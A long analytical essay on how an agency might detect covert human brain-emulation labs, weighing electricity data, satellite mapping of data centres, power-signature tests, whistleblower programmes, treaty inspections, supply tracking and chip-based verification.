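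The decision did not cover electricity bills. American courts have generally treated them as the utility's business records, which investigators can demand with a subpoena rather than a warrant. In 2012, a federal appeals court made an electricity cooperative in Alaska hand over the records of three homes in a drug investigation.

A monthly bill shows only total electricity use, but a smart meter takes thousands of readings a month, which can reveal when people wake, go out or run particular appliances. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and had fitted its customers with meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes. It kept the data for up to three years, and a residents' group sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed that collecting the data was a search, because it could reveal what was happening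 inside people's homes. But the court found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone.

The judges said that their answer might be different if the city collected the readings more often, or if police could easily obtain them. A protection agency that searched everyone's meter data for unlawful labs would be close to the situation they described. Its legal position would be much stronger if it asked a court for the data on one suspected building, but then it would need some other reason to suspect that building. Both rulings bind only American authorities, and an agency elsewhere might have more freedom or less.

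### Uranium enrichment

Miners and cannabis growers are mostly small operators. States also hide activities, and their uranium enrichment programs provide the best record of whether electricity use reveals them.

Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share to about 90%. The Manhattan Project did much of this work by gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through a series of thousands of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 gets through each one slightly faster. The pumping takes so much power that the builders of the K-25 diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gave it a 238 MW power station. That is more than eight times the central estimate of the power an emulation would need, yet neither Germany nor Japan found the plant.

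Electricity use helped American intelligence assess Soviet nuclear sites that it already suspected. In 1958, CIA analysts found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonek* of the control room for the Urals power grid. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem, described in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) how they combined it with other information to reconstruct the grid and estimate how much power went to the region's nuclear sites, including a diffusion plant. They used the electricity to work out how much a known plant could produce.

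Gas centrifuges put an end to most of this. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier uranium collects at the wall, and it needs about a fiftieth of the energy. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit and a modern centrifuge about 50. Enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, so the energy needed is

- by diffusion: 5,000 × 2,500 = 12.5 million kilowatt-hours, or a steady 1.4 MW for a year
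- by centrifuge: 5,000 × 50 = 250,000 kilowatt-hours, or a steady 28 kilowatts for a year

Older centrifuges are less efficient, and a real plant also needs lights, pumps and cooling. But even several times 28 kilowatts is only the load of a modest workshop, which is too small for anyone to detect on a national grid.

Iran built two centrifuge plants in secret. Public accounts credit informants and satellite images with their discovery, and none gives electricity an important role. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, revealed the first site, at Natanz, at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, but wrongly described it as a nuclear fuel factory. Independent analysts then concluded from satellite photographs that it was probably for enrichment, and international inspectors visited in February 2003. The second plant, Fordow, lies in tunnels under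 a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence had followed its construction for some time before Iran admitted to it in a letter to the inspectors in September 2009. The leaders of the three countries announced it publicly a few days later.

High power use doesn't guarantee discovery either. In the 1980s Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets. The Manhattan Project had used the same method, which needs far more power than centrifuges. Western governments didn't understand what the plant was for until a defector exposed the programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

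Emulation's power use may fall as enrichment's did in the move from diffusion to centrifuges. With today's computers, an emulation would draw 28 MW, a load that somebody could at least investigate. If computers improve as expected, that load will shrink within twenty years or so to that of a small centrifuge plant, and an agency that had come to depend on electricity data would gradually lose its best source.

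### When does power use give something away?

Electricity theft is the most reliable sign of a hidden activity, because the utility loses money until it finds the thief and already owns the meters. A utility has no reason of its own to investigate a lab that pays its bill. A protection agency would therefore have to ask utilities to search for labs that cause them no loss, and probably pay them for the effort.

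Electricity use that is unusual for its location is the next best clue. Sixty kilowatts stands out in a rented house but not in a cold store. Miners in Iran posed as factories for this reason, and some of those the inspectors caught had given themselves away by also stealing electricity. A lab that shared its site with a believable lawful business would be harder to pick out than any of these miners.

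Users who generate their own electricity drop out of the utility's records, as some Chinese miners did. A thermal camera may still detect them, but only if someone has a reason to point it at them.

Power data is least useful for exposing activities the state protects, because officials can choose not to look. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison, partly for helping a mining company. By the official account, the company had run more than 160,000 machines and at times used about a tenth of the city's electricity, while Xiao had officials falsify the statistics that would have revealed it. Philpot estimates that mining in Venezuela grew by a fifth between March and June 2026, even though the country reaffirmed its total ban in May. A researcher he quotes attributes nearly all of the country's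 mining to the state.

Judging by these cases, a first emulation lab would be hard to detect from its electricity use. A load of 28 MW is too large to steal for long or to hide in a house, so the lab would probably be in a data center, with a supply contract and a lawful explanation ready. If a government ran the lab, the grid company might never ask for that explanation.

A stolen copy running in somebody's home in the 2040s would look much more like an illegal mine, except that its owner would have less reason to steal power. Miners steal electricity because it takes up most of their income. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 50-kilowatt emulation would cost about $66,000 a year to run, which is less than many skilled workers earn. If the emulation worked around the clock at a skilled job, its owner could comfortably afford the bill.

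## Could power data tell an emulation lab from an ordinary data centre?

If the first emulation lab paid its electricity bill, it would look like any of thousands of lawful sites. A protection agency would have to identify it by how much power it drew or how that power changed over time. Researchers can already find the largest data centres and estimate their size from outside, but working out what a data centre computes is much harder.

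### A 28 MW site among the world's data centres

Nobody would spot an emulation lab in national electricity statistics. The central estimate for running one emulation on today's chips is a steady 28 MW, or about 245 gigawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, so the lab's share would be 0.05%. Data-centre use grew by 17% that year, or roughly 70 terawatt-hours, which is equivalent to adding one such lab about every 30 hours.

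The real load might be somewhat lower, because the 28 MW figure uses the rated power of Nvidia's servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training AI models. At that level, the emulation would draw 23 MW.

Individual sites make a better comparison than world totals. The IEA's overview page *Artificial intelligence* puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 MW and a big one built for AI at more than 100 MW. The lab would use slightly more power than a traditional data centre and much less than a big AI one. Many other businesses use as much power just as steadily. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce limits on AI hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and 137 American cryptocurrency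 mines, whose capacity averages 75 MW. They conclude that a utility can see a 10 MW load but can't tell from its size what it is for.

### What the records and images show

A utility's meters show how much electricity a site uses and when. A flat load suggests machines, as it did with the bitcoin mines, but it doesn't show what they are doing. An agency would usually need the utility's help to see the readings, since the IEA counts only 10% of the world's electricity use as covered by open-data policies. More sites may also generate their own power, as some Chinese miners did. The IEA thinks on-site gas plants may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, so a data centre with a small utility bill will be less unusual.

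A request to connect to the grid comes earlier and gives a location and a planned maximum load. According to the IEA, data centres often start with a larger connection than they need and fill up with servers over time, so a site that used 28 MW of a 100 MW connection would look like one that was still filling up.

Permits for backup generators can reveal more. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because the generators pollute the air, American developers normally need a permit that states how many there are and their capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group maps AI data centres, notes that total backup capacity often matches a site's peak load, though the largest sites increasingly have much less. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Whether they are available online depends on the local government.

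Satellite images don't depend on anyone's cooperation. Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Thermal images can add evidence that a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. But according to the same study, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

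*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed looking for undeclared data centres by their heat and energy use, then estimating their computing speed from the power they draw. This would not show which program was running, because an emulation and a chatbot can use the same chips.

### What Epoch's maps find and miss

At launch, Epoch AI's map covered 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 6 November 2026 it covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30 to 78%). SemiAnalysis, a private firm, sells similar estimates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An agency could therefore start from existing maps.

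To size a site, Epoch counts the cooling units in an image and estimates how much heat each can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Multiplying the result by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power of the whole site. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated.

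Where Epoch could compare the model's estimates with other evidence, the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch has also made larger errors. It first put a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia whose computers draw an estimated 170 MW and have about the computing power of 81,000 H100s. This shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre this large without the host government's help. However, Epoch relied partly on company disclosures, so this wasn't a test on a hidden site.

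A 28 MW lab could easily be missing from such a map. Epoch finds most sites through news, company announcements and existing databases, and acknowledges that it could miss many smaller than 100 MW. Some buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above. Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no visible fans outside. Epoch sometimes can't find out who uses a site, even when it has estimated the site's size well.

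### How small a site can anyone find?

An analyst who already has a particular building in mind can recognise smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite images at about 10 MW, based on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is one small study. The classifier also only had to judge places that somebody had already located.

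The limit makes physical sense, because large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one that does will stand out. Smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings.

| Load | Emulation that might draw it | Visible cooling | Data centres at least this large |
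|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW or more | One at normal speed on today's chips (28 MW) | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335–1,325 |
| About 1 MW | One in the late 2040s, at the high end | Chillers like a hospital's or hotel's | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| About 100 kW | One in the late 2040s, near the low end | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column come from a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and the count for 10 MW is probably too low. At 100 kW, data centres are only a small part of the problem, because the United States alone has millions of businesses large enough that they could draw as much power. These limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

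Counting chips would help only a little. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for fifty emulations at 20,000 chips each.

### Would the load have a recognisable pattern?

AI training provides the best evidence that power data can reveal what computers are doing. Thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, repeating the cycle about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models their power draw as falling by about 30% during each exchange. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter on a whole facility could detect this cycle.

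The beat's frequency drifts, so a test for one fixed frequency loses track of it. This happens because every training step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their network links are congested. Kimpson and colleagues used Viterbi tracking, which follows a signal as its frequency changes, and which they borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of sites that were running finished AI models for users (inference).

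The recordings were all simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked their model of inference against real measurements. The meter also has to take at least two readings a second. A smart meter that records every 15 minutes would average over some 900 beats, so there would be nothing to track. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that at hourly resolution, training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load, while inference varies irregularly. An agency would therefore need to install a faster meter at a site it already knew about.

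No published test of whether an emulation has a recognisable pattern of its own has come to light. The arithmetic suggests that any pattern would be faint. An emulation at normal speed takes 10,000 steps a second, far too fast for a meter that takes two readings, or even twenty. Over longer periods, its power should rise and fall with the activity of the emulated brain. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) reports that the computing cost of a neural simulation is roughly proportional to the number of signals arriving at synapses:

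signals = neurons × synapses per neuron × average firing rate × time

But in the LessWrong memo's detailed model, simulating the neurons takes most of the arithmetic, whether or not they fire. At one signal a second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and the neurons need 3 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the firing rate would add only about 5% to the arithmetic, though it would also increase the traffic between chips.

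An emulation's power use would probably be steady with small irregular changes, as it could be for many scientific simulations, but it might sometimes resemble AI training. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons in the cortex fall silent and start firing again together about once a second, close to the rhythm Kimpson and colleagues search for. An emulation that slept might reproduce this rhythm faintly in its power use. Fitting the model's settings to brain recordings could resemble AI training much more closely, since a lab might use the same methods developers use to train AI models.

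Researchers have measured the power of brain simulations, but not to distinguish them from other computing. For *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), researchers photographed the energy meter at the beginning and end of each run and assumed constant power in between. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports readings taken every tenth of a second and adds them up to find the energy per signal. Readings this frequent could show a pattern if someone looked for one. Vercellino and colleagues have published measurements at the same resolution for AI training, fine-tuning and inference on H100s, so a first comparison between brain simulations and AI workloads would not be expensive.

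Kimpson and colleagues stress that their method detects a regular schedule, not training itself, and that other computing with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. A probe inside the servers would reveal more. Their paper cites a study that distinguished AI training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using a probe clamped around a chip's power cables that took ten million readings a second. That rate would be fast enough to catch an emulation's steps, if the steps affect the chip's power at all. But an agency could install such a probe only at a site it had already found.

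### Five labs among 12,000 sites

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency did have a test that caught 95% of emulation labs and wrongly flagged 5% of other sites. The agency monitors 12,000 sites, five of which are covert labs.

- Labs flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- Other sites flagged: 11,995 × 0.05 ≈ 600

The test flags about 605 sites, of which about five are labs. A flagged site has only a 0.8% chance of being a lab, even though the test is right 95% of the time, because so few of the sites are labs. The agency also couldn't tell from the total whether any labs existed. If there were none, it would still expect about 600 flags, and chance alone would often change that number by twenty or more.

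Suppose the agency has a second test with the same error rates and applies it to the sites that the first test flagged. If the two tests are independent, an innocent site flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent site to be flagged by the second.

| Evidence | Sites flagged | Labs among them | Chance that a flagged site is a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 5 | 0.04% |
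| One test | 605 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| Two independent tests | 35 | 4.5 | 13% |
| Three independent tests | 6 | 4.3 | 74% |

An agency could reasonably look into 35 sites one by one, but independent clues are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power use and satellite images as independent, which is fair for judging whether a building contains a lot of computers but not for judging what the computers do, because an ordinary data centre has both the high power use and the cooling equipment. If half the innocent sites that failed the first test also failed the second, about 304 would remain and the chance for each would be only 1.5%. A better second clue would be one that data centres rarely produce, such as a bulk order for microscope lenses.

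Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more labs. Catching every lab would add an average of 0.25 labs to the first result. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of innocent sites would cut the list from 605 sites to about 17, each with a 28% chance of being a lab. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for that false-alarm rate by combining a whole day of readings, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated runs. Nobody can yet measure how often a test would miss emulation labs or wrongly flag other sites, because there is no human emulation to test on.

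### Rented computers

A lab that rented its chips would have no electricity account for them. The cloud company would pay the bill, and its meter would record the lab's use together with every other customer's. At a site the size of Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of the computing capacity, and the total load could look much the same whether they ran an emulation or a language model.

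Outsiders would struggle to tell how much of a data centre's power each customer uses. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, which they regard as business secrets. Even operators that lease space to many tenants often can't see how much power each rack or server uses. Epoch has a similar difficulty linking AI companies to data centres, because their deals to rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon often don't reveal which buildings they use.

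The cloud company knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. Those records would be far more useful to an agency than the power data. The company would almost certainly notice a customer that kept 20,000 chips busy for a year, though it might mistake the customer for an AI developer. The slow version of an emulation, running on a thousand ordinary servers, would stand out much less.

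### Research on clusters too small to find

Much of the work towards an emulation would happen before any of these loads appeared. Scher reports that researchers used less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop around half of the AI algorithmic innovations covered by one study. Eight H100s fit in a single server, which draws about 11 kilowatts with its cooling. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", meaning he knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he didn't analyse the question in depth.

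The figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett traced 36 innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them, then added up the computing used for each paper's experiments and noted the hardware. This leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. The amount of hardware used to develop innovations has roughly doubled every year, and if that continued, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But Barnett expects that researchers with less computing would learn to use it more efficiently.

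His finding applies best to emulation software. If the number of chips scales only with the number of neurons, the 20,000 chips for a human brain become about 16 for a mouse, drawing 23 kilowatts, and a small fraction of one chip for a fruit fly. A group could write its simulation software and run its animal emulations on machines that no search of power data would identify.

Barnett's figures are a poorer guide to the rest of the research. Language model researchers can test many of their ideas with only text and chips, while emulation researchers also need laboratories. These take more people and equipment than the figures suggest, but not much more electricity. The 60 microscopes for a million neuron experiments would draw only 60 kilowatts, at a kilowatt each.

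Emulation differs most from the AI research Barnett studied when a lab moves to a human brain. Scher points out that many AI ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so developers eventually need far more hardware to check them. An emulation lab would need far more hardware even if all its ideas were right, because a human emulation takes that much more memory. At normal speed on today's chips, the lab would go from 16 chips for its mouse emulation to at least 10,000 for a human one. Unless the human brain scan had already drawn attention, the lab's electricity use would then give an agency much to investigate for the first time.

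## What else would a protection agency need to find a covert lab?

By the time an agency had reason to investigate a lab because of its electricity use, the lab would have finished the scan and be running the emulation. To find the lab earlier, the agency would need other evidence, such as a tip, an unusual order for lenses or a donated brain that nobody can account for. The closest published model for such a search is Scher's survey of ways to enforce a ban on advanced AI research, which lists 28 measures. Eight target covert projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five apply to declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous software and knowledge from spreading.

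Scher doesn't discuss emulation, so applying his measures to it is extrapolation. The agency would have one advantage in detecting emulation work, because scanning a brain takes a large wet laboratory, which AI research doesn't need. The table lists the evidence available at each stage of the work. Its rows on microscopes and brains have no direct counterpart in the AI proposals.

| Stage | Possible evidence | Who might notice | How a lab could avoid it |
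|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Bulk orders for lenses, cameras and antibodies | Suppliers, customs officers | Use front companies or make its own parts |
| Scanning | A well-preserved human brain with no declared use | Hospitals, brain banks | Take tissue or images from a lawful project |
| Running | Thousands of AI chips, owned or rented | Chip makers, cloud companies | Use ordinary servers and run slowly |
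| All stages | Staff who talk | Tip lines, interviewers | Tell very few people the purpose |
| All stages | Large unexplained payments | Banks | Use state money |

### Informants, interviews and money

Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is a programme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has run since 2010. It pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, protects them from retaliation and lets them stay anonymous. It has paid out more than $2 billion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds. The firm settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

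If a court fined an emulation lab $1 billion, about the cost of the cheapest scan, the same percentages would give informants $100 million to $300 million. Nobody knows how much that would change people's behaviour. But if fifty people knew a lab's purpose and a reward made each of them ten times as likely to talk, the chance of exposure within ten years would rise from 11.5% to about 70%, based on Grimes's highest estimate.

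Rewards of this kind depend on a fine, and no agency can expect to collect one from a foreign government's lab. In those cases, Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that informants would need a way to report that works even under intense state surveillance. Employers might also physically stop staff from contacting anyone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* therefore suggests regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to initiate contact. The interviews could be held on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up both the interviews and the whistleblower programmes within a year.

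Interviewing researchers would be easier for emulation than for AI because there are fewer of them. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to advanced AI in the tens of thousands, while Zanichelli and colleagues count about 5,000 in emulation and neighbouring fields. If two interviewers spent a day with each of the 5,000 every year, the agency would need about 45 full-time interviewers. The field will presumably be larger by the time anyone can build a human emulation. A state could also train new, unlisted researchers, though the first of them would have to learn from someone already listed.

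Interviews work badly if the people interviewed don't know what they are part of. A technician who believes she is helping to make a brain atlas wouldn't know she had anything to report. The agency would need to tell laboratory workers which signs to report, such as an atlas project that buys computers for running a brain model but never publishes an atlas. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Because so few of the thousands tested would be guilty, most of those who failed would be innocent.

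Sting operations would suit the later stages. In Scher's version, officers pose as a covert project and see which researchers will join or which chip owners will rent to them. A protection agency could also pretend to sell a stolen emulation and arrest the buyers. This might be one of the few ways to find people who want a single copy for private use, since they need no microscopes and hardly any staff.

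An agency would rely heavily on spies to find a foreign state's covert lab. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. They doubt that states would let an international body spy on them, and suggest that countries with weak intelligence services rely on findings from countries with stronger ones. An emulation agency would then depend on what those countries chose to share. It could gather some evidence itself by reading scientific journals, as the atomic agency does, and noticing when several specialists in the same technique stop publishing.

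Payments could also reveal a lab. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how one such report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. An emulation project costing $1 billion to $16 billion over ten years would spend an average of $100 million to $1.6 billion a year. Banks would notice sums of that size, but a biotechnology company can spend as much for ordinary reasons. A more useful clue would be spending on the scale of a drug developer by a company with no drugs in trials.

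### Inspecting a suspected building

A tip is of little use unless the agency can inspect the site. The strongest international precedent for such inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and came into force in 1997. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state to settle a doubt about compliance. The accused state has no right to refuse, but the treaty's Executive Council can block the inspection by a three-quarters vote.

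The treaty text published by FAS requires the host to be told the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host then has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site's perimeter. It may cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

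These rules would work much better against a scanning lab than against a running emulation. Nobody could quietly remove 1,600 microscopes in five days, but a lab with a fast connection could send a finished emulation elsewhere and wipe its machines in that time. If the host could also log off its computers, the inspectors might learn nothing from seeing the servers. An emulation treaty would need much shorter notice and a right to examine programs while they run.

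Challenge inspections are untested in practice because no state has ever requested one, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. States have asked for other kinds of mission instead, including visits to Syria, Ukraine and Britain. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, examines why the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syria without first trying the treaty's own procedure. States are probably reluctant partly because the accuser may have to reveal how it knows, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

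The unused power has also become harder to use. Of the treaty's 193 members, 51 have not said where inspectors may enter the country, and 107 have not said which radio frequencies they may use. Most inspectors can serve for only seven years, so the organisation keeps losing experienced people, although it has recently begun to rehire some. An emulation agency might have to keep inspectors trained for decades before anyone built what they were trained to find.

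### Tracking microscopes, reagents and brains

The emulation advocacy group Carboncopies is confident that anyone planning mass destruction with emulations would "light up like a beacon on the map" because of their power use and suspicious purchases of computers. Computer purchases are a poor clue, because 20,000 AI chips are only 0.1% of those produced so far and an AI company could want them too. Purchases of scanning equipment would be a better clue, because even a ten-year scan needs several years of the world's microscope production.

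Governments already check what buyers do with sensitive goods. Under the Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department investigates arms exports before it grants a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. A similar programme for microscope parts would first need a rule requiring suppliers to report large orders. Suppose they had to report any customer who bought more than 50 high-quality objective lenses a year. A lab that wanted 1,600 at once, one for each microscope, could avoid being reported by splitting the order among 32 front companies, and would then need 7 to 11 of those companies each year to buy replacements. Each company would need a believable reason to buy lenses, and one careless director could expose the rest.

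Such a rule would also flag many innocent customers. Factories use good lenses and cameras to inspect computer chips, and drug companies run thousands of automated microscopes. Antibodies against synaptic proteins have fewer uses, so a large order for both lenses and antibodies would be more suspicious than either alone. A state could avoid the system by making lenses itself, just as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that some states will escape customs checks by making their own chips.

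An agency could ask hospitals and brain banks everywhere to record who received each well-preserved whole brain and what became of it. Brains are scarcer than lenses, but a lab might need only one. In most of the United Kingdom, the Human Tissue Authority already licenses and inspects places that store human tissue for research. The United States has no comparable national system for research tissue. The records would be little help if a volunteer had secretly arranged to die at the lab.

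An agency would have to track scan data as well as brain tissue, because a lab could scan a brain openly for some permitted purpose and then secretly run the result. For some years there would probably be only a handful of complete human connectomes, and their owners could log every copy, but stolen copies would probably go unrecorded.

### Chips and cloud customers

Running an emulation at normal speed takes thousands of chips, so an agency would want to know who owns them. The makers know their first buyers, but chips can change hands. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a way for a chip to prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that its owner cannot read. The server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels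 about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

distance = 200 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2

If a chip's answer reaches a server after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. Internet connections are rarely direct, so real systems estimate distance from typical delays. An owner with an unusually fast private connection could therefore make the chip seem closer than it is. It would be worse if an owner extracted the key and put it in a different chip, which could then answer from the approved location.

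If a lab rented its chips, the agency would need the cloud company's customer records. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. A rule for emulation would have to cover long, steady use by customers whose business didn't explain it. A lab could then split its work among several cloud companies, but only if it ran the emulation slowly.

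Cloud companies can also monitor how a program behaves. Scher notes that they already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. PNNL (2020), an American national laboratory, describes a neural network for detecting illicit programs on supercomputers. It could use measurements such as how much data moves from the ordinary processor to the graphics processor and how much power the graphics memory draws.

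Chip tracking would help little against a slow emulation on ordinary servers, which would use no AI chips. Efficiency gains would also weaken it in the long run. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that oversight through computing power depends on large, expensive clusters that regulators can track, and becomes less effective as capable systems shrink. If power needs fall as expected, an emulation in the late 2040s might need only about 35 to 700 chips of today's wattage. A register that tracked groups of 35 chips would have to include a great many businesses and universities.

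### What could a chip prove about its own use?

An inspector can't distinguish an emulation from a chatbot by measuring a building's power use, but might be able to using measurements from inside the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that count their own operations, memory traffic and messages to other chips. A secure part of the chip signs the totals with a secret key, and an inspector uses the matching public key to check that they came from that chip and that nobody has changed them.

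Counting operations alone would not be enough to find a covert lab, because a limit set to catch large AI training runs could miss a human emulation. The memo's central case needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ over a year. An AI developer using the same 20,000 chips at 500 trillion operations a second each would do about 3 × 10²⁶ in a year, roughly sixteen times as many.

AI programs rely heavily on a chip's tensor cores, which an event-driven emulation would mostly leave idle. If that pattern is real, monitoring the types of operation a chip performs would distinguish an emulation from AI much more clearly than measuring electricity use could. But an emulation might look the same as a weather model or another scientific simulation, and nobody has run a detailed human-scale emulation to compare.

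An owner could also prove facts about a program without handing it over. The chip would run an approved checking program in a sealed area and report only the result. Proving that the chips ran a particular approved program would be easier than proving that an unfamiliar program was not an emulation, so the most reliable rule might be to let large clusters run only programs on an approved list. Scher considers the same idea for AI models and warns that its closest precedent, copy-protection software for films and music, has a poor record.

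O'Gara and colleagues go further and propose chips that need a licence to work. Each licence would unlock a set amount of computing, after which the chip would slow down or stop until its owner got another licence. An agency could refuse to renew a suspicious site's licences without finding out where the site was.

Owners would have strong reasons to tamper with such chips. They could add pointless calculations to disguise a program, or alter the meters. Most chip security protects an owner from outsiders, but here the suspected attacker is the owner, who has unlimited physical access to the chip. Redesigning chips can also take years, and any scheme would miss chips already sold without it, so a lab could buy old ones.

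Companies worry that data leaving the chip would expose their trade secrets, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that a regulator with too much access could hinder lawful business or restrict personal freedom. Reporting only a yes or no would reduce these risks. Emulation adds another risk that their report doesn't discuss, because the data on the chip may include somebody's memories. An inspector with full access could read those memories or copy the person. Holding emulations would also make the agency a target for thieves, so it should hold one only to rescue it.

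### The law an agency would need

Before it could ask for a warrant, an agency would need a law that defines what is forbidden, and emulation is hard to define. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, defines a whole-brain emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long periods. A lab could escape that definition by deleting a few abilities or restarting the emulation every hour. The post also notes that researchers must produce partial emulations before whole ones, so a ban on complete human emulations would leave most of the work legal. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats the level of detail as a set of trade-offs, which gives legislators no natural threshold to write into law.

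A physical definition would be easier to enforce. A law might require a licence to run any model with more than a billion neurons whose individual connections came from human tissue. That would exempt a mouse emulation, with 70 million neurons, and the Fudan simulation, whose connections were drawn at random. The limit would have to be far below the brain's 86 billion neurons, because about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, and people born without one can still think and speak. But a fixed limit would miss a smaller emulation that suffered, and the law might not cover a generic emulation with generated connections, because its individual connections wouldn't have come from human tissue.

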